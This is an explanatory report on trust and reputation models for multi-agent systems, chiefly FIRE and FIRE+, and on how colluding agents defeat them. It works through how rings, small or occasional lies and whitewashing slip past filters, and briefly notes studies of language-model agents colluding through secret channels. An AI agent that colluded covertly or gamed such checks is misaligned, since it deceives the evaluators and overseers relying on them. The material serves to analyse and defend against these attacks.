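# Detecting and preventing collusion among agents with trust and reputation models

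## Trust, reputation and collusion among agents

A software agent uses a trust and reputation model to estimate how well another agent will behave before dealing with it. Researchers developed these models for open multi-agent systems, which Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt described in *FIRE* (2004) as systems where many parties own the agents and any agent can enter or leave at any time. Examples include file-sharing networks, online marketplaces and crowdsourcing platforms. An agent in such a system often has to give work to a stranger whose quality it cannot check beforehand, so it relies on the stranger's record, including reports from other agents.

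Reputation reports determine which agents get work, so agents can profit from false ones. Rating collusion occurs when a group coordinates false reports for its own gain.

### Choosing a provider

Suppose a publisher's software agent needs ten thousand scanned pages transcribed, and a dozen transcription services offer to do the job. The publisher's agent is the evaluator because it has to decide whom to trust. The service it is considering is the target. Witnesses are earlier customers of that service who tell the evaluator how their jobs went. An agent's role depends on the situation, so the publisher's agent may become a target itself next week if it sells something.

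If the evaluator has hired the service before, it can compute direct trust from those jobs. An early method, the Beta Reputation System, treats each job as a success or a failure and estimates the chance that the next one will succeed. After r successes and s failures, the estimate is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), so two good jobs out of two give 0.75, and fifty out of a hundred give 0.5. The first estimate is higher but rests on only two jobs. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Trust Management Systems*, use these two records to explain why some models also compute a certainty value, which rises with the amount of evidence and falls when the evidence conflicts.

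How much direct experience is enough? One scheme in their survey gives direct trust a weight γ and other agents' reports the remaining weight, 1 − γ. The weight starts at zero and grows with each dealing until the evaluator has N_min dealings behind it, after which the reports no longer count. The threshold comes from a standard statistical bound:

N_min = −(1 / 2ε²) × ln((1 − ϑ) / 2)

where ε is the error the evaluator will accept and ϑ the confidence it wants. For an error of 0.1 at 95 per cent confidence, N_min is 185. The publisher would have to commission 185 jobs from a service before it could ignore everybody else's opinion of it, and the calculation assumes that the service does not change in the meantime. Few evaluators will ever get there with any one target, and at the first dealing, where γ is zero, the decision rests wholly on what others report.

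The target's reputation is an estimate built from those reports. In *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing*, Wu and Konstantinidis (2025) distinguish reputation from trust, which is one party's subjective belief about what another will do, and from trustworthiness, which is the quality the other party actually has. A party can therefore have a high reputation but low trustworthiness, and colluders exploit that difference. Most models combine direct trust with reputation in some way, and FIRE, the model Huynh and his co-authors proposed, adds two further sources of evidence.

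### False praise, false complaints and honest dealers who lie

Ballot stuffing is false praise that raises an accomplice's reputation. In *Using Trust and Reputation for Detecting Groups of Colluded Agents*, Cotronei, Giuffre and colleagues (2025) define collusion only in these terms, as secret cooperation in which two or more agents give each other highly positive feedback. Requiring proof of a transaction before accepting a rating stops invented customers, but not a ring whose members really do trade with each other. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru (2009), in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, point out that such a ring can generate genuine, verifiable transactions faster than honest agents do, and so gain reputation faster or outnumber the complaints of real victims.

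Bad-mouthing is the reverse, in which agents make false complaints to lower a rival's reputation. One liar usually does little harm, so the attack tends to need a group. A designer could make bad-mouthing impossible by counting only positive reports, but then the publisher's agent could never warn anyone about a service that lost its pages. Making the model less sensitive to complaints has a milder form of the same drawback. As Hoffman and colleagues explain, low sensitivity protects a target against a lying group but also lets a bad target cheat for longer. A harder problem is that if the members of a group behave well in everything except their complaints about one service, those complaints may look exactly like the ones a bad service would have earned.

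That kind of good behaviour also makes a subtler attack possible. A sacrificial witness deals honestly in its own trades, then uses the reputation it has earned to vouch for cheats. The publisher's agent might have bought page scans from such a witness ten times without trouble. If it keeps one trust score for each agent, those purchases also raise its trust in the witness's reports on transcription services, although selling good scans is no evidence of honest reporting. *On the Impact of Witness-Based Collusion in Agent Societies* (2009) named this class of attacks witness-based collusion and reported experiments in which models with a single dimension of trust were vulnerable in ways that models with independent dimensions were not. FIRE+, an extension of FIRE, applies this idea by keeping witness trust, meaning trust in an agent as a source of reports, separate from trust in it as a partner.

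### Neighbouring attacks

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many agents. The evaluator may then receive five glowing reports that all come from one operator but look the same as reports from five conspirators. Checks that tie each identity to a separate owner would expose the single operator but not five real conspirators. Hoffman and colleagues note that malicious groups can attack reputation systems even when no one holds a false identity.

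In whitewashing, which needs no accomplice, the transcription service collects bad ratings, drops its identity and returns under a new one. This works best when a model counts only complaints, because a newcomer then looks as good as a veteran with a spotless record. Treating newcomers with suspicion makes the attack less effective but also disadvantages honest newcomers. Attackers can also combine methods. A service whose reputation is nearly ruined may have accomplices bad-mouth the customers who complained. Since many models weight a witness's report by the witness's own reputation, the complaints then count for less and the service can put off changing its identity.

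Task collusion is different because it takes place in the work itself. For example, two of the transcription services might secretly agree to divide the customers between them and quote the same high price. Both would still deliver clean text on time, so satisfied customers would rate them honestly, and both would have excellent reputations while the publisher overpaid. *Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing groups of AI agents built on language models, includes an example without a market, in which agents in a simulated classroom use a secret channel to pursue a side aim of delinquency. It measures the advantage that the coalition gains and uses a language model to assess the messages, rather than relying on ratings.

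A reputation model works only from ratings. It cannot detect harm from a secret agreement if that harm never affects a rating, either because the victims do not notice it or because the system does not collect ratings on it. Better statistics would not change this. Trust methods may still catch some task collusion indirectly, for instance when customers notice the price and give both services lower ratings. Because this depends on the customers, a better way of filtering witnesses would not help.

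### Why counting heads fails

The damage that a few false reports can do is easy to work out. Let ratings run from −1, a complete failure, to +1, a complete success. Four honest witnesses have hired the transcription service, found the work poor, and rate it −0.5 each. Three colluders rate it +1. The plain average is

(4 × −0.5 + 3 × 1) / 7 = 1/7 ≈ +0.14

and a service that every honest customer disliked appears slightly better than neutral. If the evaluator hires anyone above zero, the colluders have won with a minority of the votes.

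Colluders need fewer false witnesses to promote a mediocre service than a very bad one. If honest witnesses report −q and colluders report +1, the average turns positive once colluders make up more than q/(1 + q) of the witnesses. This threshold is a third for q = 0.5 and a sixth for q = 0.2. Colluders need more than half only when honest witnesses rate the service at −1. The same calculation applies to bad-mouthing, with the signs reversed.

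The natural repair is to discard reports that lie far from the rest. Take a simple filter that finds the median report, throws out everything more than 0.5 away from it, and averages what remains. With the same four honest witnesses and a growing number of colluders, it gives these results:

| Colluders heard | Plain average | Average after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.50 |
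| 2 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| 3 | +0.14 | −0.50 |
| 4 | +0.25 | no reports left |
| 5 | +0.33 | +1.00 |

The filter works perfectly with up to three colluders, but with five it does worse than no filter. The median has then moved to +1, so the filter removes the honest reports as outliers. The evaluator ends up with a perfect score for a bad service, whereas a plain average would have partly reflected the complaints.

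The published filters are more elaborate but can fail under the same condition. Yu and colleagues describe one, built for the Beta Reputation System, that pools all reports into a majority opinion and drops those in its extreme tails. Another uses clustering to find groups of extremely positive and extremely negative reports. If neither group is a clear majority, it discards both; otherwise it accepts the majority group. According to Yu and colleagues, both methods fail in hostile settings where most witnesses are malicious.

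"Most witnesses" here means most of the witnesses who report to the evaluator, so a small share of colluders in the population is weak reassurance. A market may contain a thousand honest agents and five colluders, but if only four of the honest agents have ever hired the service being evaluated, the colluders outnumber the honest witnesses. Colluders will also answer every request, since that is their purpose, while an honest customer has little reason to respond.

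The evaluator needs other evidence to decide between conflicting reports. It can test them against its own experience of the target, but it asked for reports because it had little experience. The ReGreT model assesses witnesses by their social relations with others in the community, which requires data that many systems do not have. TAUCA, a method described by Yu and colleagues, detects when witnesses' rating behaviour changes and looks for correlations between the suspicious witnesses. Its designers invited users of an online competition platform to attack it with biased ratings, and it remained effective even where one attacker controlled several identities. A group that spreads its false reports over months would presumably be harder to detect this way.

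### Detection, resistance and deterrence

A designer who wants to protect the publisher's agent can aim at three different results, and success at one does not bring the others.

Detecting collusion means identifying the colluders, usually by looking for agents that interact almost exclusively with each other. The strict version of this search looks for a clique, a group in a network whose members are all linked to one another. Finding a clique of a given size is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Hoffman and colleagues surveyed the field and found only heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually work. Attackers can make this pattern harder to spot by also trading honestly with outsiders. Hoffman and colleagues call attackers who do this "moles", an established term.

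Detection can also produce false positives, where an honest agent is wrongly treated as a colluder. Four small publishers that hire each other's staff, like the results and say so would form a tight cluster of mutual praise, which a detector could mistake for a ring. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) lists several open problems for AI agents, including distinguishing collusion from beneficial cooperation, attributing a coordinated pattern to particular agents, and dealing with agents that are easy to copy or modify. The paper also considers sanctions and rewards for whistleblowers as possible remedies, but sanctions require stable identities, because a colluder that can return under another name loses little when it is identified.

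Resistance means limiting what colluders gain, whether or not anyone knows who they are. The filter in the table achieves this for up to three colluders, keeping the estimate at −0.5 without accusing anyone. In *DART*, a framework for analysing trust models, Salehi-Abari and White argue for testing explicitly for this property, which they call "exploitation resistance", because adversaries in real environments tend to attack the trust model itself. Resistance also harms honest witnesses whose experiences are unusual. If the service ruined only one customer's handwritten pages, that customer's report would be ignored along with the false ones.

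Deterrence means making collusion unprofitable, so that an attacker who weighs the costs and gains does not try it. Suppose the market charges 2 credits for every rated job. The three colluders in the example then pay 6 credits for three sham jobs. That deters them if the target's improved reputation earns it 4 credits, but not if it wins a contract worth 500, so the cost of lying has to rise with the potential gain. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, aims for deterrence by combining several signals so that manipulation is unprofitable but genuine contribution is rewarded. In his simulations, ranking each account by its weakest signal made collusion rings lose rank once they went beyond small-scale cheating, but it also made rank a poorer guide to quality among honest accounts. Deterrence also fails against an attacker who wants to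 ruin a competitor whatever the cost.

### Kinds of evidence

Simulations dominate this field because the experimenter knows who is lying and can vary the attack at will. However, researchers often build their own test environments around the conditions their model was designed for, so a good result covers only the attacks included in the test. Evidence of a weakness is more conclusive, since one workable attack is enough to show it. For example, Salehi-Abari and White simulated "con-man" agents, which build up trust and then abuse it in repeating cycles, and their results implied that such an agent could always exploit FIRE and two other models by choosing the right period. Proofs cover every strategy their assumptions allow, including untried ones, but those assumptions may not hold in a working market. Records of real systems show how people behave when they have something to gain, but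 they seldom include reliable labels for who was colluding, and no one can rerun them under a different defence. Experiments with AI agents show what particular models do under particular instructions, and a different model or prompt may give a different result.

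## How the FIRE model computes trust

FIRE estimates the rating that a target will probably earn in its next interaction with the evaluator. It draws on four sources because any one of them may be empty. For example, the publisher's agent may never have hired a given transcription service and may know nobody who has. Each evaluator calculates trust itself, so the agents' owners need not agree on a central reputation service. The formulas below come from *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006), which describes this version of FIRE and tests it by simulation. Each rating covers one aspect of the service, such as quality or delivery, in one interaction, on the scale from −1 to +1.

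### Four sources of evidence

Interaction trust is FIRE's name for direct trust. The publisher's agent rates the service after every job and by default keeps its ten latest ratings of each service.

Role-based trust comes from rules that the agent's owner writes. Each rule specifies the roles of the two parties, the expected performance, and how strongly the owner believes in the rule, from 0 to 1. Under one of the paper's example rules, an agent expects ordinary sellers to deliver slightly lower quality than agreed, with an expected rating of −0.2 and a belief strength of 0.3. Under another, an agent expects complete honesty from a team-mate. Huynh and his co-authors did not measure what this component contributes, because such rules depend so heavily on the application.

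Witness reputation uses other customers' ratings, which the evaluator has to find by referral:

1. The evaluator sends a query to the acquaintances most likely to know the target. The default is two.
2. An acquaintance that has dealt with the target returns its ratings.
3. An acquaintance that has not returns the names of two of its own acquaintances, and the evaluator asks them.
4. The search ends when the evaluator has enough witnesses or when a chain of referrals reaches its limit, by default five links.

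If nobody knew the target and no agent was named twice, the evaluator would query 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 agents before giving up. The designer has to decide what makes an acquaintance likely to know the target. The simulations used distance, on the assumption that agents know their neighbours best.

With certified reputation, the evaluator can skip this search because the target supplies the ratings. After each job, the transcription service asks its customer, called a referee, for a signed rating. It keeps the best ratings and shows them to prospective customers, much as a job applicant shows references. A digital signature proves who wrote a rating and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is true. Because the target chooses which ratings to show, Huynh and colleagues expected them to overstate its quality and gave this source the lowest weight of the four.

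### From ratings to one number

Each component K turns its ratings into a trust value by taking a weighted mean:

T_K = Σ(ω_i × v_i) / Σω_i

where v_i is a rating and ω_i its weight. For role-based trust, the weight is the strength of the rule. For the other three components, it depends on the age of the rating:

ω = e^(−age/λ)

With the default λ of about 7.2, a new rating has a weight of 1, and the weight halves every five rounds of the simulation. FIRE took most of its method for computing interaction trust from ReGreT but replaced ReGreT's recency weight, which depended on when the ratings were made and not only on the time between them. In ReGreT, ratings made at times 1 and 2 received weights of one third and two thirds, whereas ratings made at times 100 and 101 received almost equal weights.

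Each component also computes a reliability between 0 and 1, FIRE's version of a certainty value. It has two parts. The first grows with the number and freshness of the ratings:

ρ_R = 1 − e^(−γ × Σω_i)

With the default γ of about 0.69, this gives 0.5 for one new rating, 0.75 for two and 0.875 for three. The second part falls as the ratings spread out around their mean:

ρ_D = 1 − ½ × Σ(ω_i × |v_i − T_K|) / Σω_i

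The component's reliability ρ_K is the product of the two. The overall trust value is then another weighted mean, in which each component counts according to its reliability and a coefficient W_K that the user chooses:

T = Σ(W_K × ρ_K × T_K) / Σ(W_K × ρ_K)

The default coefficients are 2 for interaction trust, 2 for role-based trust, 1 for witness reputation and 0.5 for certified reputation. The reliability of the overall value is Σ(W_K × ρ_K) divided by 5.5, the sum of the coefficients.

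### A worked example

Suppose the publisher's agent has hired a poor transcription service twice. It rated the first job −0.8, ten rounds ago, and the second −0.2, five rounds ago. The ratings have weights of 0.25 and 0.5, so interaction trust is (0.25 × −0.8 + 0.5 × −0.2) / 0.75 = −0.40. The first part of the reliability is 1 − 0.5^0.75 = 0.41. The weighted average distance of the ratings from −0.40 is 0.27, so the second part is 0.87. The reliability is the product of the two parts, 0.35. The agent also has the rule about ordinary sellers, hears from four honest witnesses and receives two references from the service. All the witness ratings and references are five rounds old.

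| Component | Ratings | Trust value | Reliability | Coefficient × reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction trust | −0.8, −0.2 | −0.40 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Role-based trust | −0.2 (rule) | −0.20 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Witness reputation | −0.9, −0.7, −0.3, −0.1 | −0.50 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Certified reputation | +0.6, +0.8 | +0.70 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

The overall trust value is −0.26, with a reliability of 0.36. The service's hand-picked references raise the result a little, but they cannot outweigh the other evidence.

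### Simulations with honest agents

Huynh and his colleagues tested FIRE in a simulated market on the surface of a sphere. The market had 100 providers of a single service: 10 good, 40 ordinary, 45 bad and 5 intermittent, whose quality varied at random. Each interaction gave the consumer a utility between −10 and +10. Good providers averaged between 5 and 10, ordinary ones between 0 and 5, and bad ones between −10 and 0. Quality fell with distance once a consumer was outside a provider's normal range. Consumers usually chose the nearby provider they trusted most, but sometimes tried an unknown one, especially early on.

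Three groups of 500 consumers competed over 500 rounds. One used FIRE and one chose providers at random. The third used SPORAS, an earlier model in which a central service collects every rating and keeps one reputation for each provider. A separate experiment compared FIRE with a version that lacked certified references. The average utility per interaction was:

| Group | 1st interaction | 3rd | 5th | 10th |
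|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPORAS | 0.20 | 1.80 | 3.53 | 3.62 |
| FIRE | −0.16 | 2.30 | 5.06 | 5.53 |
| *Separate experiment:* | | | | |
| FIRE without certified references | −0.50 | −0.35 | 0.40 | 2.57 |
| FIRE with certified references | 0.71 | 2.94 | 5.02 | 5.89 |

Random choice yielded about −1 throughout. FIRE trailed SPORAS slightly on the first interaction, then led by about 2 units, even with far fewer ratings. After ten rounds, FIRE used an average of 3.28 ratings per evaluation, and SPORAS used 15.55. Huynh and colleagues attribute the lead to the extra weight FIRE gives to the evaluator's own experience. In this market, a distant consumer's honest rating could poorly predict the service the evaluator would get, and SPORAS treated all ratings alike. The size of the lead therefore depends partly on how strongly distance affects quality in the testbed.

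Certified references helped most early on, when consumers had little experience. Huynh and colleagues' 2004 experiments used a market with only 10 bad providers, 25 intermittent ones and a steady turnover of consumers. In this market, the references helped for the first 44 interactions. After that, consumers without them caught up, and those with them occasionally did slightly worse, because providers showed only their best ratings.

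The 2006 experiments also tested FIRE in a market that changed as it ran. In separate tests, up to 2 per cent of providers or 5 per cent of consumers were new each round, providers' quality drifted, providers or consumers moved, or each provider had a 2 per cent chance per round of switching to a completely different profile. Profile switching hurt FIRE most, lowering its average utility from around 6 to around 4. With all the changes active at once, FIRE stayed between 4 and 5, while SPORAS did about as badly as random choice. FIRE adapts quickly because it soon discounts old ratings, but this also favours agents that alternate between good service and cheating. Salehi-Abari and White exposed this weakness with their con-man agents.

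Every agent in these experiments reported honestly, and researchers still use FIRE as a reference model under that assumption. *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) compares FIRE with Lygizou and Kalles's "Create Assemblies" (CA) model, in which providers use feedback from past customers to decide whether they are fit for a job. The latest version of CA did better than FIRE when providers switched profiles, although FIRE remained competitive under extreme changes. The simulations assume willing and honest agents, so they do not test collusion.

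### Checking witnesses against experience

Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, in *On Handling Inaccurate Witness Reports*, dropped the assumption that witnesses are honest. Their extension treats reporting as a service in its own right, which the evaluator can rate like any other. The publisher's agent remembers what each witness told it about the transcription service. If it then hires the service, it compares each report v_k with its own rating of the job, v_a, and gives the witness a credibility rating:

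- 1 − |v_k − v_a| if the two differ by less than a tolerance threshold, which the experiments set at 0.5
- −1 if they differ by the threshold or more

Suppose the job is rated −0.5. A witness that reported −0.3 gets a credibility rating of 0.8, and one that reported +1 gets −1. The evaluator uses the interaction trust formula to combine a witness's credibility ratings, so recent ones count more. It then multiplies the weight of each new report by the witness's credibility, or ignores the report if that credibility is zero or negative. An unknown witness starts with a credibility of 0.5.

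ReGreT also judges witnesses by experience, but it compares their reports with what the evaluator already believes about the target. That requires earlier dealings with the target and can penalise a witness for correctly reporting that the target has changed. FIRE instead compares the reports with the outcome of the next job, so the evaluator must risk a bad job before it can catch the witness that recommended the target.

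In his doctoral thesis, *Trust and Reputation in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Huynh (2006) applied the same method to referees but kept a separate credibility score for that role. An agent may lie more freely as a witness than as a referee, because a witness's report reaches only the agents that ask for it, while the target can show a reference to anyone.

### How much lying the extension tolerated

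In the witness experiments, liars raised or lowered their true ratings, some by 0.3 to 1.0 and others by 1.0 to 2.0. The share of liars varied from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 20 percentage points, and the liars in a run either all raised their ratings or all lowered them. Consumers using only FIRE's interaction trust and witness reputation always did better than those using SPORAS. The pattern held when the liars lied only 25 or 75 per cent of the time. Huynh concluded that performance was close to that among honest agents as long as fewer than half of the reporters were inaccurate.

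FIRE's consumers eventually recovered even when every witness exaggerated. They found good providers at first, because the exaggeration left the ranking of providers mostly unchanged. But their own ratings of those providers then seemed low compared with the inflated reports about providers they hadn't tried, so they switched to ordinary and bad providers. After enough disappointments, they ignored all witnesses and relied on their own experience.

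These lying agents had no accomplices. Each distorted its reports on every provider in the same direction, unlike a group promoting one of its members. SPORAS even coped fairly well with false complaints because they lowered the scores of good and bad providers alike, whereas real bad-mouthing targets a rival and changes the ranking.

The experiments on referees came closer to testing collusion. Each dishonest consumer overrated up to four "friend" providers in its references, and in half of the set-ups it also underrated all the others. Consumers using FIRE's interaction trust and certified reputation did better than those using SPORAS except when all of the referees told large lies in both directions. In that case, they rejected every reference and did worse. Huynh judged their performance robust, especially when fewer than half of the referees colluded. When 80 per cent of referees lied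 in this way, consumers took longer to reach a stable level of performance, and that level was lower than among honest agents.

Small lies were harder to filter than large ones. The lies ranged from 0.3 to 1.0, so if the simulation drew them evenly, about 29 per cent were smaller than the 0.5 threshold. A simulated consumer also chose its friends at random from nearby providers, which spread the false praise across the market. The experiments did not test a ring in which every member promotes the same target.

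They also do not show how often the method would classify honest witnesses as liars in practice. Huynh and his co-authors chose the 0.5 threshold by hand after observing that honest ratings in their testbed never varied by more than that. In a market with less consistent services, the same threshold would penalise honest witnesses, and a higher one would miss more liars. Huynh's thesis proposes adjusting it automatically to the variation in quality the evaluator sees.

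### Where colluders get in

The basic model assumes that witnesses will answer and tell the truth. Huynh and colleagues acknowledged that willingness "is not a trivial assumption" and suggested that users of the model secure witnesses' cooperation by agreement or by paying for reports. Payment would attract colluders as well as honest customers. A colluding acquaintance can also exploit the referral process by claiming not to know the target and referring the evaluator to its accomplices.

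Certified references are even easier to corrupt, because the target chooses which ones to show. A service with forty unhappy customers and two accomplices can present two excellent references with valid signatures. Honest customers may also hesitate to sign a bad reference, because the target will read it and could retaliate. Huynh and colleagues recognised this problem but left it for later work.

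The reliability formula adds to the damage. The following is a derivation from the formula, not an experimental result. If every report has the same value v, the weighted mean T_K is also v. Every difference |v_i − T_K| is then zero, and

ρ_D = 1 − ½ × 0 = 1

whether v is true or false. Honest customers who had different experiences produce some spread, so their ρ_D is below 1. If two sets of reports are equally numerous and equally fresh, FIRE therefore gives more weight to a unanimous lie than to honest reports that vary.

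Unanimity can at most double the weight of a set of reports. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average distance from the mean cannot exceed 1, which it reaches when half the weight lies at each end. So ρ_D never falls below 0.5, although the paper describes it as ranging down to 0.

If four colluders who all report +1 replace the four honest witnesses in the worked example, the reliability of witness reputation rises from 0.64 to 0.75, and the overall trust value rises from −0.26 to +0.27. Most of the change in trust comes from the false ratings themselves, since overall trust would still reach +0.23 if the reliability of witness reputation had stayed at 0.64. The reliability of the overall value also rises, from 0.36 to 0.38, so the evaluator is now slightly more confident in a wrong assessment of the service.

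Colluders get this bonus only if they are the evaluator's only witnesses, or if the target selects them as referees. When honest witnesses also report, colluders increase the spread of the ratings. In the earlier example of four honest reports and three false ones, ρ_D would drop to 0.63 if all seven reports were equally recent. FIRE would then give witness reputation less weight, but its value would still be the plain average of +0.14.

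FIRE also weights ratings rather than witnesses. A witness returns all the ratings it has stored for the target, up to ten by default. A single colluder that claims one perfect job in each of the last ten rounds contributes a total weight of about 5.8. The four honest witnesses in the worked example, who each had one job five rounds ago, contribute 2.0 between them. The colluder's ratings outweigh theirs, and witness reputation comes out at about +0.62.

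The credibility extension reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. If the four colluders and the referees are all new to the evaluator, each starts with a credibility of 0.5. The overall trust value is then +0.14 instead of +0.27, which may still be enough to win the service a job. If the job receives a rating of −0.5, the credibility of all four colluders drops to −1 and the evaluator ignores them from then on. The ring can regain its influence by whitewashing, because new identities start at 0.5. Setting the starting value at 0 would make this harder but, as usual, would also disadvantage honest newcomers.

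A ring can also keep its identities by telling small lies or lying only occasionally. A witness that always exaggerates by 0.4 gets a credibility of about 0.6 if the service is consistent, which is more than an honest stranger has. A witness that gets −1 for outrageous lies a quarter of the time and 0.9 the rest of the time averages 0.75 × 0.9 − 0.25 × 1, or about 0.43, if its lies are spread evenly. It has almost as much influence as a stranger and can reserve its lies for important contracts.

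The evaluator tests a report only after hiring the target, so a false complaint that deters it from hiring goes untested. Unless the evaluator occasionally tries services with bad reputations, it may never discover that the witnesses lied.

The check can also lower an honest referee's credibility. Suppose a referee truthfully rated the transcription service +0.8 for its one good job. The service chooses to show the publisher's agent that reference because it is unrepresentative, then delivers poor work and earns −0.5. The ratings differ by 1.3, so the referee receives a credibility rating of −1 for a truthful reference.

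All of these checks judge each reporter separately. The extension never checks whether several witnesses praise the same targets or make the same errors, which is the kind of evidence FIRE+ uses to look for colluding groups.

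## How FIRE+ detects colluding witnesses, and what its simulations found

FIRE+ gives every agent a separate trust score as a witness and compares witnesses' reports to find the ones that may be lying for an accomplice. Basit Qureshi, Geyong Min and Demetres Kouvatsos designed it for mobile phones that exchange files directly when they come within range, without a central server, and presented it at a conference in 2010. The fullest account is Qureshi's doctoral thesis (2011), *Trust Management for P2P application in Delay Tolerant Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*. Qureshi, Min and Kouvatsos (2013) later published a journal version, *Countering the collusion attack with a multidimensional decentralized trust and reputation model*. The trust calculations do not depend on phones, so the publisher's agent can be the evaluator here too.

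### Two ways to plant a false report

In target-witness collusion, a witness that deals with both the evaluator and the target praises the target because the witness and target are working together. One example is the sacrificial witness described earlier, which sells the publisher good scans and vouches for a cheat.

In witness-witness collusion, the false rating reaches the evaluator through honest intermediaries. The publisher's agent asks three firms it deals with about a service, but none of them has hired it, so they rely on two other firms that have agreed to promote the service or ruin its reputation. The three firms honestly repeat the false rating to the publisher's agent, which has good reason to trust them.

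Witnesses can also make false complaints for reasons other than harming a rival. Qureshi suggests that they might falsely criticize a good target to keep it from being swamped with requests, because other agents' requests would compete with their own for its time.

He blames both attacks on the same mistaken assumption, that an agent which behaves well as a partner will also report honestly. This explains target-witness collusion better than witness-witness collusion. In witness-witness collusion, the three firms are honest as partners and as reporters, but the evaluator mistakenly treats a relayed rating as first-hand.

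### The enticer experiments

Salehi-Abari and White, who call sacrificial witnesses "enticers", had already made the same diagnosis. In *Witness-Based Collusion and Trust-Aware Societies* (2009), they claimed that models with independent dimensions of trust are not vulnerable to this kind of collusion.

Their later account of the DART framework describes the experiments. Each simulation had a network of 200 agents, in which neighbours repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma. Two agents that cooperated earned 3 points each, and two that cheated earned 1 each. If one cheated and the other cooperated, the cheat earned 5 and the cooperator earned 0. An agent could drop a neighbour it no longer trusted. Before answering a stranger's request to connect, it could ask its neighbours about the stranger.

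In one run, 150 "trust-aware" agents shared the network with 50 malicious ones, and after 400 steps the two groups had separated completely. In another run, ten enticers replaced ten of the malicious agents. The groups no longer separated, even though fewer agents were cheating. The trust-aware agents kept the enticers as neighbours because they were good partners, and the enticers kept recommending malicious agents. Trust-aware agents also dropped considerably more connections than in the first run. Salehi-Abari and White use the number of dropped connections to measure risk, since a dropped connection usually means that the agent had accepted a neighbour it came to distrust.

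They then gave the trust-aware agents a separate score for each neighbour's honesty as a witness and weighted the neighbour's reports by that score. These agents dropped considerably fewer connections than agents with a single score. This shows that the separate score reduced the risk, which is weaker than the 2009 paper's claim that such models are not vulnerable.

The experiment also spared the evaluator the hardest part of the job, which is working out which witnesses lied. Each witness gave an opinion and, a fixed number of steps later, sent the evaluator a message revealing whether that opinion had been honest. Salehi-Abari and White explain that this message stands in for the evaluator's own judgement, which they leave to other research. Their results therefore show how useful separate witness trust is once an evaluator can tell who lied, but not how it would find out.

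FIRE+ is designed to fill this gap. It uses the same three levels of trust, formula for weighting reports, and measure of dropped connections as DART. It adds a stored history of ratings, a graph of who has dealt with whom, and a rule for deciding which witnesses are suspect.

### Two scores for every agent

The evaluator in FIRE+ gives each agent a direct trust score and a witness trust score, both between −1 and +1. For each score, it classifies the agent as trustworthy if the score is above an upper threshold λ, untrustworthy if it is below a lower threshold μ, and "not yet known" if it is in between.

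The update rule goes back to a model that Bin Yu and Munindar Singh published in 2000. In the version that Salehi-Abari and White use, a good experience changes a positive score T to

T + α(1 − T)

and a bad experience changes a negative score to

T − β(1 + T)

where α and β are fixed step sizes between 0 and 1. (In their notation β is itself negative.) Each step is smaller than the last. With both set at 0.1, five accurate reports in a row take a witness from 0 to 0.41, and three exposed lies take it from 0 to −0.27. Two further formulas apply when an agent with a positive score behaves badly or one with a negative score behaves well.

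Qureshi replaces the fixed steps with counts of good and bad interactions, but his formulas as printed can require division by zero. If an agent has a positive score but more bad interactions than good ones, the evaluator divides by the number of good ones, which may be zero. This can easily happen in his simulations because agents start with some trust in each other.

The evaluator then combines the witnesses' ratings of the target into a weighted average:

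Reputation = Σ(φ(T_j) × v_j) / Σφ(T_j)

where v_j is the rating from witness j, T_j is the evaluator's trust in that witness, and φ turns trust into a weight:

- 0 if T_j is below μ
- (T_j − μ)/(λ − μ) if T_j lies between the thresholds
- 1 if T_j is above λ

FIRE+ does this calculation twice, first with direct trust as T_j and then with witness trust. The first gives what Qureshi calls direct reputation, and the second gives witness reputation. An enticer has a high weight in the direct reputation calculation, but it loses its weight in the witness reputation calculation as the evaluator catches it lying.

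This resembles the credibility extension that Huynh and his co-authors built for FIRE, which also scores an agent's reporting separately from its other services. In both models, the evaluator compares the service it was led to expect with the service it received. FIRE+ differs mainly in what it does before the evaluator hires anyone.

### Histories and graphs

The evaluator stores its information in a rating history. Each entry contains:

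- the agent that gave the rating and the agent it concerns
- the number of good and bad interactions
- the trust value and the time of the rating
- whether the rating came from direct dealings or a referral
- a confidence value, γ

Confidence matters most for detecting collusion. It initially measures an agent's experience, so it is higher for agents with many good interactions, but the collusion rule also raises and lowers it.

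The evaluator uses these entries to draw a graph of its own dealings, a graph of what witnesses have told it, and a graph combining the two. Links in the direct graph record good and bad interactions, and links in the witness graph record how many of a witness's recommendations proved accurate or inaccurate. In one of Qureshi's examples, a node has dealt with two neighbours, knows of another agent through them, and has heard about two more from witnesses, so it can map a network of six, including itself. The map contains only information that has reached that node, whereas methods that search a whole rating network need data from all of it.

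### The rule that flags colluders

Qureshi gives two inconsistent descriptions of how FIRE+ detects collusion. In his discussion of an example network, the evaluator looks for witnesses whose recommendations are often similar to each other and unlike everyone else's, which would be evidence about them as a group. It becomes more suspicious if its own dealings with the target later prove the recommendations wrong.

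His pseudo-code is simpler:

1. The evaluator calculates the target's witness reputation from the recommendations it has received.
2. It takes each recommender that is already in its history with a confidence above zero, and measures the gap between that agent's rating and the witness reputation.
3. If the gap is smaller than a tolerance δ, collusion is "doubtful" and the recommender's confidence rises.
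4. If the gap is larger than δ, collusion is "probable" and the confidence falls.
5. If the confidence reaches zero, collusion is "definitive". The evaluator deletes the agent from its history and discards the recommendation.

The accompanying text differs on the third step, where it leaves the confidence unchanged. The notation in the second step is also ambiguous. It subtracts the witness reputation from a stored trust value, which is read above as the witness's own rating because the history appears to store that rating for a referral. If the stored value were instead the evaluator's own trust in the target, all witnesses to that target would receive the same verdict, and confidence in honest witnesses would fall along with confidence in liars.

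On either reading, the rule never compares one witness with another, so it treats two agents that have given the same false ratings for months like two strangers who happen to be wrong on the same day. The evaluator builds the graph, but the pseudo-code does not search it for groups. The rule is therefore an outlier filter with memory, and it catches colluders only while their ratings differ from the weighted average.

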